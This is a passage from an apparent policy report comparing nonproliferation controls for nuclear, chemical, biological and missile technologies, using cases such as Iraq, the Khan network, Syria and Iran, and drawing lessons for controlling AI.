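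The SS-20 missile carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one. Plutonium in a warhead emits neutrons, some of which pass through the wall of the missile's canister. Inspectors placed a neutron detector outside the canister, and the pattern of readings showed whether it held one warhead or three. They didn't have to open the canister, and the readings revealed little about how the warheads worked, so the test avoided much of the trade-off between transparency and security.

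Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no equivalent, because no accepted measurement can show in advance whether a system will behave harmfully. An outside detector cannot distinguish between two drones that have the same processor but different software.

### The supplier lists

In addition to safeguards on what a state already has, supplier lists help control what it can buy. The NPT forbids members to export nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process it, to states without nuclear weapons unless safeguards will apply to the material. The treaty does not name the equipment, so in 1971 a group of exporting states began meeting under a Swiss official, Claude Zangger, to draw up a list. The Zangger Committee published the first version in 1974. It became known as a trigger list because an order for anything on it triggers a demand for safeguards. The list includes reactors,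 reprocessing plants and centrifuge parts.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group was formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear test. It brought in France, which was then outside the NPT, and published guidelines in 1978. These included a trigger list of exports that require safeguards, and asked members to show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology.

Both lists at first covered equipment made for nuclear work. Iraq showed how far a country could get with ordinary industrial goods, so in 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group added a second list of dual-use items, such as very strong steels, carbon fibre and precision machine tools. It also began to require buyers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities, rather than only on the item sold. In 2008 the group exempted India from this condition at the urging of the United States, which wanted closer relations with Delhi.

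### Where the controls failed

*Nonproliferation, Safeguards, and Export Controls*, an undated slide presentation, sorts the routes to a bomb by what a state has promised. Some states never promised to forgo nuclear weapons. Others could join the NPT and then leave, or stay in it while building secret plants or diverting material from a declared one. Traditional safeguards protected only against diversion from declared plants, and the states that caused the most alarm mostly took other routes.

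India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974 and called the test peaceful. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied and that used American heavy water. India had promised to use the reactor for peaceful purposes, but it had not joined the NPT, and no inspectors verified that it kept the promise. Denial failed because the suppliers had not insisted on safeguards.

Iraq had joined the NPT. In the 1980s inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear centre and confirmed that the declared material was in place, while Iraqi scientists worked on enrichment in other buildings on the same site. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers uncovered a large secret programme. Part of it used electromagnets to separate uranium, a method the United States had used in the 1940s and then dropped as inefficient. Earlier inspections had missed the programme largely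 because the rules confined inspectors to declared places. Efforts to deny Iraq enrichment technology only partly succeeded, because it could build the electromagnetic machines from ordinary industrial equipment and European firms sold it centrifuge parts. Even so, after about ten years of work it had not made enough enriched uranium for a bomb.

**The Khan network** sold uranium enrichment technology to other states. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch contractor to Urenco, a European enrichment company. He took centrifuge designs and supplier names home to Pakistan, which used them to enrich uranium for its own bombs. He later sold designs and equipment to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A factory in Malaysia made parts, and traders in Dubai shipped them to buyers. In October 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and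 Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme two months later.

Efforts to deny parts to A.Q. Khan's network failed because it bought or made them wherever export controls were weak. Political pressure also failed. The United States knew a good deal about Pakistan's nuclear programme in the 1980s, but it needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan.

The Khan case also shows that weapon designs can be easier to obtain than the material to build them. Khan's drawings crossed borders about as easily as a computer file does today, and Libya received a design for a bomb. But it never got an enrichment plant running, so it could not make the enriched uranium a bomb needs. If Libya had instead bought a targeting model for drones, it could have loaded the model onto a cheap computer board and used it.

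North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let safeguards inspectors in until 1992. It said that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but analysis of the inspectors' samples indicated that it had done so several times. North Korea refused the IAEA's request to see two suspected waste sites, and in 1993 it announced that it would leave the treaty. A 1994 deal with the United States froze its plutonium production until 2002, when the Americans accused it of a secret uranium programme and the deal collapsed. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

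North Korea's plutonium programme was detected, but other governments could neither persuade the country to stop nor accept the risks of forcing it to. The uranium programme was harder to detect. In 2010 North Korea astonished visiting American scientists by showing them a finished centrifuge hall.

### Iran up to late 2026

Iran kept its enrichment plant at Natanz secret until an opposition group exposed it in 2002. In 2006 the IAEA reported Iran to the Security Council, which ordered it to halt certain nuclear activities and then imposed sanctions (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). A 2015 agreement suspended the sanctions in return for limits on enrichment and closer inspection. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran later began enriching uranium to 60 per cent.

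Counting worked well during this period. Inspectors had access to every declared site, including the enrichment plants, until Israel and the United States bombed them in June 2025. This access allowed the IAEA to estimate that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent when the attack began, according to *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (Murphy, 2026). At 60 per cent, that is about 265 kg of uranium-235, or a little over ten significant quantities. The IAEA also said it had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme.

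Later that month, Iran suspended cooperation with the agency under a law passed by its parliament (Xinhua, *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council*, 2026). The IAEA (2025) reported that by November 2025 inspectors had returned to many of the sites the bombs had missed but could not enter the damaged ones. In February 2026 a new war stopped all inspections in Iran, and when they resumed in June, they covered only the Bushehr power station. The IAEA (2026) told its board that month that it had lost continuity of knowledge over material, including the highly enriched uranium.

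The gap in inspectors' knowledge extends beyond the stockpile. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, the day the bombing began. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

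In September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to three, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council again. One long-standing complaint was that Iran had not cooperated with an investigation into traces of uranium that inspectors had found at undeclared sites. Western officials suspect that the traces come from a secret weapons programme that ended in 2003 (ABC News, *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council*, 2026). Iran denies having sought a weapon. Sanctions are unlikely because Russia and China, which voted against the resolution, can veto them in the council.

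*Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* (Najafi, 2026) says that the bombing has made safe access "materially impossible" and that the IAEA has never reported the diversion of even one gram. The agency did withdraw its inspectors for their safety. But even if Iran cannot offer safe access, that does not establish where the uranium is, and Iranian officials have ruled out sending it abroad. *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (RFE/RL, 2026) quotes Mohsen Rezaei, who heads Iran's security council, as saying that Iran would not remove "a single atom" of it.

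Iran also worries about what inspectors might reveal. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reports that Iran has told the IAEA that talks on monitoring cannot go ahead under threat of attack, and has objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. Coe and Vaynman's model predicts this sort of refusal. Iran may have other reasons to keep inspectors out, including wanting to keep the option of a bomb.

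All three kinds of control failed in Iran at different times. Denial failed when Khan's network supplied centrifuge technology. Detection failed until 2002, then worked for most of two decades, until the political arrangements that gave inspectors access broke down. As of late November 2026, there is no public evidence that Iran has built a bomb, but no outside body can account for its most dangerous material.

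### How much the controls explain

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. More than 180 others have promised never to acquire any, and none of them is known to have a bomb. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before joining the NPT in 1991.

Baker finds no known major failure of safeguards in states that had also adopted the Additional Protocol. The older system repeatedly missed secret plants, but each programme was discovered or ended before it produced a weapon. This is a good record, though it would not include a deception that succeeded.

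Controls may be only part of the reason so few states have nuclear weapons, because most never tried to build them. Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and Brazil all have enrichment plants. *Is the IAEA's Safeguards Strategic Plan Sufficient?* describes countries with such plants as "within arm's reach" of nuclear weapons. Withholding enrichment equipment cannot explain why these four countries have no nuclear weapons, because they already own it. American protection, the cost of a weapons programme and domestic opposition are more plausible reasons.

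Libya and Iraq, by contrast, wanted a bomb and had the oil money to pay for one, but could not get enough fissile material. South Korea and Taiwan fall in between. Each took steps towards a weapon in the 1970s and backed down under American pressure, which in South Korea's case included getting France to cancel the sale of a reprocessing plant. The pressure was political, but it worked partly because a bomb programme needed a large plant that few countries could sell.

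Inspections can also reduce the demand for weapons, because a government that knows its neighbour's uranium is under seal has less reason to start its own programme. This makes it hard to separate the effect of controlling material from the effect of low demand, as does the lack of evidence from states that never started a programme. Some had no interest in a bomb, while others may have decided against one because of the cost of making the material.

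Controls probably explain little about why rich states under American protection have no nuclear weapons, but a good deal about why poorer states with fewer engineers have none. In Iraq and Libya, they gave other governments time to act. Iraq had spent about a decade on enrichment when the 1991 war and the inspections that followed ended its programme, and Libya was still waiting for centrifuge parts when it agreed to give up its own.

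## Chemical and biological weapons and inputs shared with industry

Chemical and biological weapons require no ingredient as scarce as enriched uranium. Companies worldwide use toxic chemicals to make plastics, pesticides and medicines. Most microbes that armies have considered as weapons occur in nature, and vaccine plants and breweries use tanks that could grow them. Yet almost every government has promised never to possess either kind of weapon, and most appear to keep the promise.

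Governments control exports of materials for chemical and biological weapons through the Australia Group, but they check compliance with the two weapons treaties very differently. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which opened for signature in 1993, has an organisation of about 500 people to implement it, including inspectors. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature in 1972, has a handful of staff in Geneva who organise meetings and collect reports.

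### Iraq's suppliers and the Australia Group

In early 1984 a UN team found that Iraq had used chemical weapons in its war with Iran. The CIA later estimated that these weapons caused more than 50,000 Iranian casualties, according to Pearls and Irritations' *The Australia Group at 40*. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned such attacks, but no treaty stopped Iraq from making the weapons or foreign companies from selling it the ingredients. According to the Australia Group's official history, Iraq got at least some of these ingredients through legitimate trade.

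In the early 1980s Iraq needed foreign sellers because it could not make the process equipment or the precursors, the chemicals used to make the final agent. It ran its chemical weapons programme behind a state pesticide company, which gave foreign contractors a believable reason to do business (UN, 2006). UNMOVIC (2005), the UN commission then handling inspections in Iraq, counted more than 200 foreign suppliers to the country's chemical, biological and missile programmes between the mid-1970s and 1990. They included companies, brokers and government agencies, and some built entire plants. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *The trail to Samarra*, West German authorities investigated two firms over equipment for a complex at Samarra, and one of them went into liquidation in 1985, blaming the uncertainty caused by the investigation.

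Several countries responded to the UN finding with export controls of their own. Their lists differed, and buyers soon tried to evade the controls. Australia therefore invited the countries with controls to a meeting in Brussels in June 1985, and 15 of them attended, along with the European Commission.

A scandal in Libya led Australia Group members to tighten their rules a few years later. A network of Western suppliers had enabled Libya to build a chemical weapons plant at Rabta, according to *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann, 2025). Governments can also wrongly suspect a plant of making weapons, because chemical plants look much the same from outside whatever they make. West German intelligence believed for more than five years that Libya had a weapons plant near Abu Kammash, fitted out by German firms, and officially withdrew the claim in October 1988 (The Trench, 2018).

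The Australia Group extended its controls to biology in 1991. It now has 42 member countries plus the European Union, and keeps five control lists, which cover chemical precursors, chemical manufacturing equipment, biological equipment, human and animal pathogens, and plant pathogens. Members also agree not to undercut one another, so a buyer refused by one country should not be able to get the goods from another. "Catch-all" rules extend licensing to unlisted goods that may be going to a weapons programme.

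Brockmann finds that the Australia Group has agreed on changes to its lists more consistently than the other three supplier groups, partly because Russia is not a member. But not every seller belongs to the group, so a buyer can get a controlled item from countries that do not control it, a problem export officials call foreign availability. According to Iran Watch's *A History of Iran's Chemical Weapon-Related Efforts*, American sanctions since the late 1990s have identified companies in China, India and Russia as main suppliers to those efforts. India has since joined the group, but China's application has stalled, which SIPRI attributes to members' worries about Chinese exports.

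Some buyers also deceive the members' licensing officers. *Use Cases for Emerging Technologies to Strengthen Export Controls on Biological Items* (Brockmann and Héau, 2025) describes front companies, shipments through free ports, and forged end-use certificates with the clause against re-export removed.

UN inspections in Iraq after 1991 controlled dual-use goods better than ordinary export licensing does. Inspectors monitored the country's imports of these goods, and UNMOVIC (2006) had a high degree of confidence that none went to banned work. But Iraq had just lost a war, and the Security Council had ordered it to accept inspectors who could follow the goods to the factory, which ordinary export licensing does not allow the seller's government to do.

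The Australia Group probably makes chemical weapons slower and more expensive to produce for a country with little industry, such as Iraq in 1980. Iraq depended on foreign suppliers because it lacked factories; the chemicals were never scarce. The group can do much less about a country that already has a large chemical industry.

### How the chemical convention sorts chemicals

The CWC came into force in 1997 and has 193 members. It treats every toxic chemical as a weapon unless a member holds it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against attack, and in a quantity that fits that purpose. This wide definition closes a loophole in the law from before the First World War, which banned poison gas only when projectiles released it. Lamberth and Scharre point out that Germany's first large chlorine attack, at Ypres in 1915, was technically legal because the gas came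 out of canisters.

Inspectors cannot watch every toxic chemical, so the Chemical Weapons Convention sorts those of most concern into three lists, called schedules. It sets stricter rules for chemicals with fewer peaceful uses.

| Schedule | What it lists | Main rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weapon agents and close precursors with little or no peaceful use | A country may hold no more than one tonne in total, for purposes such as medicine and defensive research |
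| 2 | Chemicals that industry uses, but not in large quantities | Plants declare amounts above thresholds of between 1 kg and 1 tonne a year, and larger users receive inspections |
| 3 | Chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, a First World War gas now used in plastics | Plants declare production above 30 tonnes a year, and inspections start above 200 tonnes |

The treaty also covers thousands of plants that make other organic chemicals, because some of them could switch to making weapons. Its list grades chemicals by how likely a company is to have an innocent reason for handling them. This helps officials distinguish civilian from military work, because they do not have to guess what the company intends.

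Each member declares its relevant plants every year. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then visit some of them to check that the plant and its records match the declaration and that the plant makes no Schedule 1 chemicals. They give 48 hours' notice for a Schedule 2 plant and five days for a Schedule 3 plant. Before the pandemic, they made about 240 visits a year, and nearly 5,000 sites were open to inspection, so the average site could expect a visit about once every 20 years, though the OPCW visits the most sensitive sites far more often. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, try to detect the loss of separated plutonium within a month.

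Chemical inspectors could not account for material the way nuclear inspectors do, even if they had more staff. If a plant makes 10,000 tonnes of a chemical a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, the error could be as large as 100 tonnes, or about 8 per cent of the roughly 1,300 tonnes in Syria's declared stockpile.

The treaty provides challenge inspections for cases of serious suspicion. A member can demand an inspection of any site on another member's territory, declared or not, and the host has no right to refuse. The OPCW's executive council can block a request only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours. Under "managed access", the host may cover sensitive equipment and negotiate which rooms the inspectors enter. This eases the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe.

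No member has ever requested a challenge inspection. A government that did so would have to reveal some of its intelligence, would look foolish if inspectors found nothing, and might face a retaliatory request. The power to request one may still deter some cheating, but members have less reason to fear it each year it goes unused.

The destruction of declared stockpiles has gone much better. Eight countries declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, and OPCW inspectors verified the destruction of all of it. Russia had the most, about 40,000 tonnes, and finished destroying it in September 2017. The United States finished destroying its nearly 28,000 tonnes in July 2023, 11 years after the treaty's final deadline. Verifying this destruction was simpler than monitoring industry because the weapons were already in storage, and inspectors only had to confirm that each one entered a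 destruction plant and did not leave it.

Inspectors could verify only what a country had declared. In March 2018, less than six months after Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile, someone poisoned a former Russian spy in England with Novichok, a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention added the Novichok family to Schedule 1 in 2019. In July 2026 Britain imposed sanctions on seven Russian scientists and two laboratories over the attack and the 2024 death of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, according to *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026). An assassin needs only a tiny quantity, which industrial inspections would be unlikely to find.

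### What inspectors caught and missed in Syria

In August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes, Russia proposed a deal, and Syria joined the CWC within weeks. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, more than air strikes could plausibly have removed. Despite the civil war, ships had carried the last of them out of the country by June 2014 for destruction elsewhere.

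Syria's declaration was incomplete, and the OPCW soon suspected this. Its experts compared the declaration with documents, interviews and samples, and found traces of chemicals that Syria could not explain. The government amended its account many times, but 19 of the experts' 26 questions were still open at the end of 2024.

The attacks also continued. In April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible. Syria and Russia rejected the finding, and Russia vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate.

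OPCW investigators later found that the Syrian air force had also dropped cylinders of chlorine on Douma in 2018, killing 43 people. Chlorine is not on any of the schedules, because cities everywhere use it to treat water. Using it as a weapon breaks the treaty, but members do not have to account for their stocks of it. A listing that kept chlorine from Syria would also have left the country without clean water.

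After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the new authorities invited inspectors, and the OPCW estimated that more than 100 sites might need to be checked. IDSA's *Four Decades of the Australia Group* notes that the group's members praised this work in 2025. Inspectors had correctly said for a decade that the old government's chemical weapons declaration was false, but they could not force the government to correct it.

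### Why pathogens resist counting

Nuclear inspectors can rely on an old count of sealed uranium because uranium does not multiply. A bacterium that divides every half hour becomes about a million bacteria in ten hours, so the amount in a laboratory's freezer is a poor guide to how much the laboratory could have next week. A thief can also take a sample too small to see without visibly changing the original stock. AI models can likewise be multiplied, or stolen without visibly changing the original, and copying them costs even less.

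Smallpox is a partial exception because the disease no longer occurs in nature and only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, officially hold the virus. Most other pathogens of concern still infect people or animals somewhere, and hospitals and veterinary services keep samples for diagnosis.

American customs officers face the same problem. They can seize suspicious biological material but lack standard procedures for identifying it, according to *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* (Atanda, 2026).

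Equipment also reveals little about whether it is being used for weapons. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) gives the example of a fermenter, which can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. Such shared equipment is one reason Vaynman and Volpe put modern biotechnology in their "dead zone".

Inspectors in Iraq tried to account for its banned weapons, including biological ones, by drawing up "material balances" that compared what Iraq said it had made with what they could confirm. But the UN (1999) report that contains these balances warns that inspectors had not verified all of the declared totals. A balance could therefore add up even if the total Iraq declared was false.

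### The Soviet programme

The BWC bans microbes and toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification. Whether an agent is allowed therefore depends on its purpose, as it does under the chemical treaty, but only the chemical treaty provides inspectors to judge that purpose. A BWC member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the five permanent members have vetoes. Russia made the first such complaint in 2022, about American-funded laboratories in Ukraine, and the council declined to investigate.

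The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three depositaries, the governments that keep its official texts. Soon after signing, it expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the new work took place at Biopreparat, an organisation that officially developed vaccines and medicines and did make some. The programme employed tens of thousands of people.

In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected the plant, but scientists argued about the evidence for years, because cattle get anthrax and people can catch it from meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the military cause only in 1992.

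Other governments learned the scale of the programme from a defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and fled to Britain in 1989. British and American experts visited four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991. They saw much that fitted his account, but their hosts offered a defensive or medical explanation for each item. Russia agreed to further visits in 1992, but these ended within a few years because the governments could not agree on access to military sites. Outsiders have never inspected Russia's main military biological laboratories.

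This history does not seem to prove that inspections would be useless, as is sometimes claimed. The visitors in 1991 already knew what to look for, and what they saw made the official story harder to believe. Routine visits to declared laboratories might have forced the Soviet Union to maintain a more elaborate lie, as nuclear declarations force cheating states to do. Without a defector, though, the visits probably would not have settled the matter.

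### The failure of the 2001 protocol and the talks in 2026

Members of the BWC began negotiating a verification protocol in 1995. By 2001 the chairman had a draft of about 200 pages that provided for declarations, visits to laboratories and investigations of suspected violations. That July the United States rejected it and refused to work on any revision, and the talks collapsed.

The Americans argued that the protocol would expose the secrets of honest countries without catching a determined cheat. Daley lists disputes over commercial confidentiality, biodefence and export controls among the causes of the protocol's failure. Drug companies feared that inspectors would learn how they made their products. Biodefence laboratories study dangerous microbes to prepare for an attack, so an inspector could mistake their work for a weapons programme or learn where a country's defences were weak.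 In September 2001 the New York Times reported on secret American biodefence projects that some experts thought came close to breaking the treaty.

The dispute over exports concerned two articles of the treaty. One forbids members to help anyone acquire biological weapons, and the other promises them the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes. Several developing countries considered the Australia Group a breach of the second article and wanted the protocol to weaken the group, but Western members refused.

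The United States ended the effort, but other governments also had doubts. The physical features of biology made each dispute worse. Companies and biodefence laboratories would have had less to fear if inspectors could have checked compliance from outside, as they did when they used a neutron detector on a missile canister.

Formal talks on verification did not resume for two decades. A working group began meeting in 2023 to find ways to strengthen the treaty, with compliance and verification as one of its seven subjects. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), by staff of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, describes the group's August 2026 session. With five negotiating days left, delegates had made progress on a body to review new science but still disagreed about transfer controls, the same issue that had divided negotiators in 2001.

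The last session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told delegates that the treaty still provides no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*, a path towards verification is under discussion, and the group hopes to send its recommendations to a review conference in 2027. Even full agreement this month would produce only a plan for further work on verification, and inspectors would still be years away.

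### Screening orders for DNA

Governments have looked for something in biology that they can control without a treaty, and many experts now favour controlling the companies that make DNA. A researcher who wants a stretch of DNA sends its sequence to a supplier as a text file, and the supplier builds the molecule and posts it back. Anyone can download the sequences of many dangerous pathogens, but the files themselves cannot infect anybody. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describe synthesis as the point at which a digital sequence becomes physical genetic material, and therefore as the main chokepoint for preventing misuse.

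To screen an order, the supplier compares the requested genetic sequence with a database of dangerous ones and checks that the customer is a real person or institution with a legitimate reason for the order. If something looks wrong, the supplier asks questions, refuses the order or informs the authorities.

Larger companies began screening DNA orders voluntarily in the late 2000s. The American government issued voluntary guidance in 2010 and tied screening to federal research funding in 2024. On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced the 2024 rules with a stricter policy, described in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, which must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA), verify their customers and keep records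 for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, will test the screening systems. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

Elsewhere the rules are looser or still in draft, as Mehta and Hopkins found.

| Place | Position on screening |
|---|---|
| European Union | Proposed law for all suppliers, with penalties of up to 5 per cent of annual revenue; adoption expected in 2027 |
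| United Kingdom | Voluntary guidance since 2024 |
| New Zealand | A bill to require screening has stalled over other provisions |
| China | No national policy, though some large companies follow an industry code |

*Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the American advocacy group ARI, cites expert estimates that 20 per cent of synthetic DNA orders go unscreened. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that an outsider can identify. These figures can both be right if a few large companies fill most of the orders. The remaining 600 or so suppliers still matter, because someone planning harm would look for one that does not screen orders.

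Even companies that screen orders can miss suspicious ones. Zakaria and colleagues describe a test in which a fictitious organisation with no laboratory placed orders that should have raised concern. Thirty-six of 38 suppliers shipped them, including 12 of 13 members of the industry's own screening consortium. Suppliers see only their own orders and have no routine way to share information about them.

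The new American policy also does not cover privately funded work, which accounts for an estimated 25 per cent of research on human pathogens in the United States, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Two bills in Congress would extend screening to all suppliers. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and leaders of companies that make DNA signed an open letter supporting such a law, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Companies that already pay for screening have a financial interest in a law that would require their competitors to pay for it as well.

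Benchtop synthesisers may be harder to control. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* points out that these machines make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, which moves some synthesis away from the suppliers that governments rely on to check it. Under the November policy, new machines must refuse any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, but machines already in use need not. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, whose criticisms appear in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), notes that the policy encourages makers to buy back old machines but does not require it. She adds that people can alter an organism without ordering synthetic DNA.

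Of the four conditions for control through an input, DNA synthesis clearly meets the function condition, because customers order part of the organism itself. It only partly meets the necessity condition, since pathogens also exist in nature and in stored samples. It is not very scarce, and it is becoming less so as suppliers and synthesis machines become more common.

Harmful biological uses are easier to distinguish from legitimate ones than one might expect from biology's reputation. A DNA supplier can read an order and get some idea of what the product would do, whereas a shop selling a computer board cannot tell whether the buyer will load software for a drone or a door camera. This advantage is not permanent, because AI tools can now design sequences unlike any in a database, and screening companies have had to update their methods.

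Screening can also protect secrets, and laboratory inspectors have no comparable method. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* describes SecureDNA, a free system that compares orders with its database while both are encrypted. According to the paper, this keeps customers' designs private and prevents anyone from extracting a catalogue of dangerous sequences from the database.

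Some of the strongest supporters of screening are now cautious about how long it will work. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) wrote *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* for Sentinel Bio, a charity that funds the field. They want more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. But they acknowledge that new laboratory methods and AI agents have already exposed weaknesses in current screening, and that screening may become less robust than they had hoped. They are starting to consider checks elsewhere, such as at contract laboratories and collections of live pathogens.

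### Bans on weapons of limited value

If chemicals and pathogens are so hard to control, the supply of inputs cannot explain why so few states have chemical or biological weapons. Lamberth and Scharre instead argue that governments weigh how useful a weapon is against how horrible it seems. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than chemical ones, yet the nuclear powers keep them because nothing else gives the same political leverage. Chemical weapons are less useful, so governments could do without them. They conclude that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable.

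The military case against gas is fairly strong. Wind can blow it back, and masks and suits protect trained troops, although the gear slows them down. Most armies can do more damage with ordinary explosives. Germs work slowly, are hard to aim and may spread to the attacker's own population. When President Nixon gave up American biological weapons in 1969, the United States already had nuclear weapons and had little to gain from a cheaper weapon of mass destruction that poorer countries might copy.

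Iraq is the best evidence against this explanation. According to the UN, Iraq told inspectors that chemical weapons had made a significant difference to the outcome of its war with Iran. Syria evidently found them useful too. Western governments have accused Russia of using chemical agents against Ukrainian soldiers. Gas could drive soldiers out of trenches that shells had failed to clear.

These cases suggest that the value of a chemical weapon depends on the victim's protection and ability to retaliate. Iranian soldiers often lacked protection early in the war, Syrian civilians had none, and neither could respond in kind. In the Second World War, both sides in Europe had large stocks of gas but did not use them on the battlefield, partly because each expected retaliation. Fear of retaliation may explain restraint as much as the weapons' low value does. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's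 study of 48 interstate wars from 1900 to 1991, which found that when one side broke the laws of war, the other almost always did the same.

The Soviet Union spent heavily on biological weapons even though it had thousands of nuclear warheads, perhaps because its leaders did not believe that the Americans had ended their own programme. American intelligence agencies assess that some countries have offensive biological programmes today. The ban on biological weapons has no inspectors, so nobody can say with confidence how well countries are complying.

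Calling a weapon useless because armies gave it up risks circular reasoning, since decades of prohibition have discouraged research that might have made gas or germs more effective. Still, generals had doubts about gas well before the CWC, and many of the treaty's members have all the factories they would need to make it. Low military value, fear of retaliation and public disgust explain their restraint better than a shortage of ingredients does.

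This explanation for restraint does not fit guided drones. If autonomous navigation raises hit rates even half as much as Ukrainian soldiers and companies told CSIS, restraint would require an army at war to give up a capability it badly wants.

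## Missiles and large drones controlled by range, payload and endurance

In 1987, Canada, France, Italy, Japan, Britain, the United States and West Germany founded the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) to make long-range missiles, which can carry nuclear or chemical warheads, harder to buy. The regime now has 35 members and, like the other supplier groups, is voluntary.

The MTCR covers drones as well as missiles. Its members judged how dangerous a drone is by how far it can fly and how much it can carry, and American officials later added how long it can stay in the air. All three criteria concern the aircraft rather than its software.

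### Two numbers and two categories

Category I, the more restricted of the regime's two categories, covers complete rockets and uncrewed aircraft that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. The founders took 500 kg as the weight of a simple nuclear warhead and 300 km as the range a missile would need in a small theatre of war. Category I also includes major subsystems such as rocket stages, engines and guidance sets. Members should refuse nearly all Category I exports, whatever the buyer's purpose, and never sell a factory that makes these items.

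Category II covers propellants, gyroscopes, heat-resistant carbon materials and many other parts, along with complete vehicles that can fly 300 km with a smaller load. Members judge these exports case by case.

Reducing a missile's payload can often extend its range. In the 1980s Iraqi engineers roughly doubled the range of the Scud, a Soviet missile that carried about a tonne for 300 km, by shrinking the warhead and adding fuel. Officials therefore have to work out how far a missile could fly with a different payload rather than rely on the seller's figures.

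The range and payload thresholds suited nuclear missiles because they limit the ability that causes concern, which is carrying a warhead to its target. Key components were also scarce, since few companies in 1987 made large rocket motors or precise gyroscopes. Space launchers were harder to distinguish from missiles, because a rocket that launches satellites can also launch warheads, so the regime applies the same limits to both.

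### Programmes it slowed and sales it missed

The Arms Control Association credits the regime with helping to slow or stop several missile programmes. The best-known is the Condor II, a missile with a planned range of about 1,000 km that Argentina was developing with Egypt and Iraq. The project relied on European companies for much of its technology. In 1988 American agents arrested an engineer in California who was trying to send Egypt carbon material for missile parts. Argentina cancelled the Condor II in the early 1990s and joined the regime in 1993. Brazil, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan also shelved missile or space rocket projects.

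Export controls were only part of the reason the Condor missile program ended. Argentina's new civilian government wanted better relations with Washington, and Egypt received large amounts of American aid. But the Condor depended on foreign firms, so the United States could block what they supplied while it applied political pressure.

This worked much less well once a seller outside the regime could offer a complete missile. North Korea obtained Scuds from Egypt around 1980, copied them and sold the copies in the Middle East. It later developed a larger missile, the Nodong, which became the basis for Pakistan's Ghauri and Iran's Shahab-3, both tested in 1998. In December 2002 Spanish sailors boarded a ship bound for Yemen in the Arabian Sea and found 15 North Korean Scuds under sacks of cement. The United States let the ship go because no law allowed anyone to seize the cargo.

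China, which has never joined the Missile Technology Control Regime, sold Pakistan M-11 missiles in the early 1990s. It gave their range as 280 km with an 800 kg warhead, just short of the regime's 300 km threshold. American officials replied that the M-11 could fly more than 300 km with a 500 kg warhead, and in 1994 China accepted that the threshold should apply to a missile's inherent capability.

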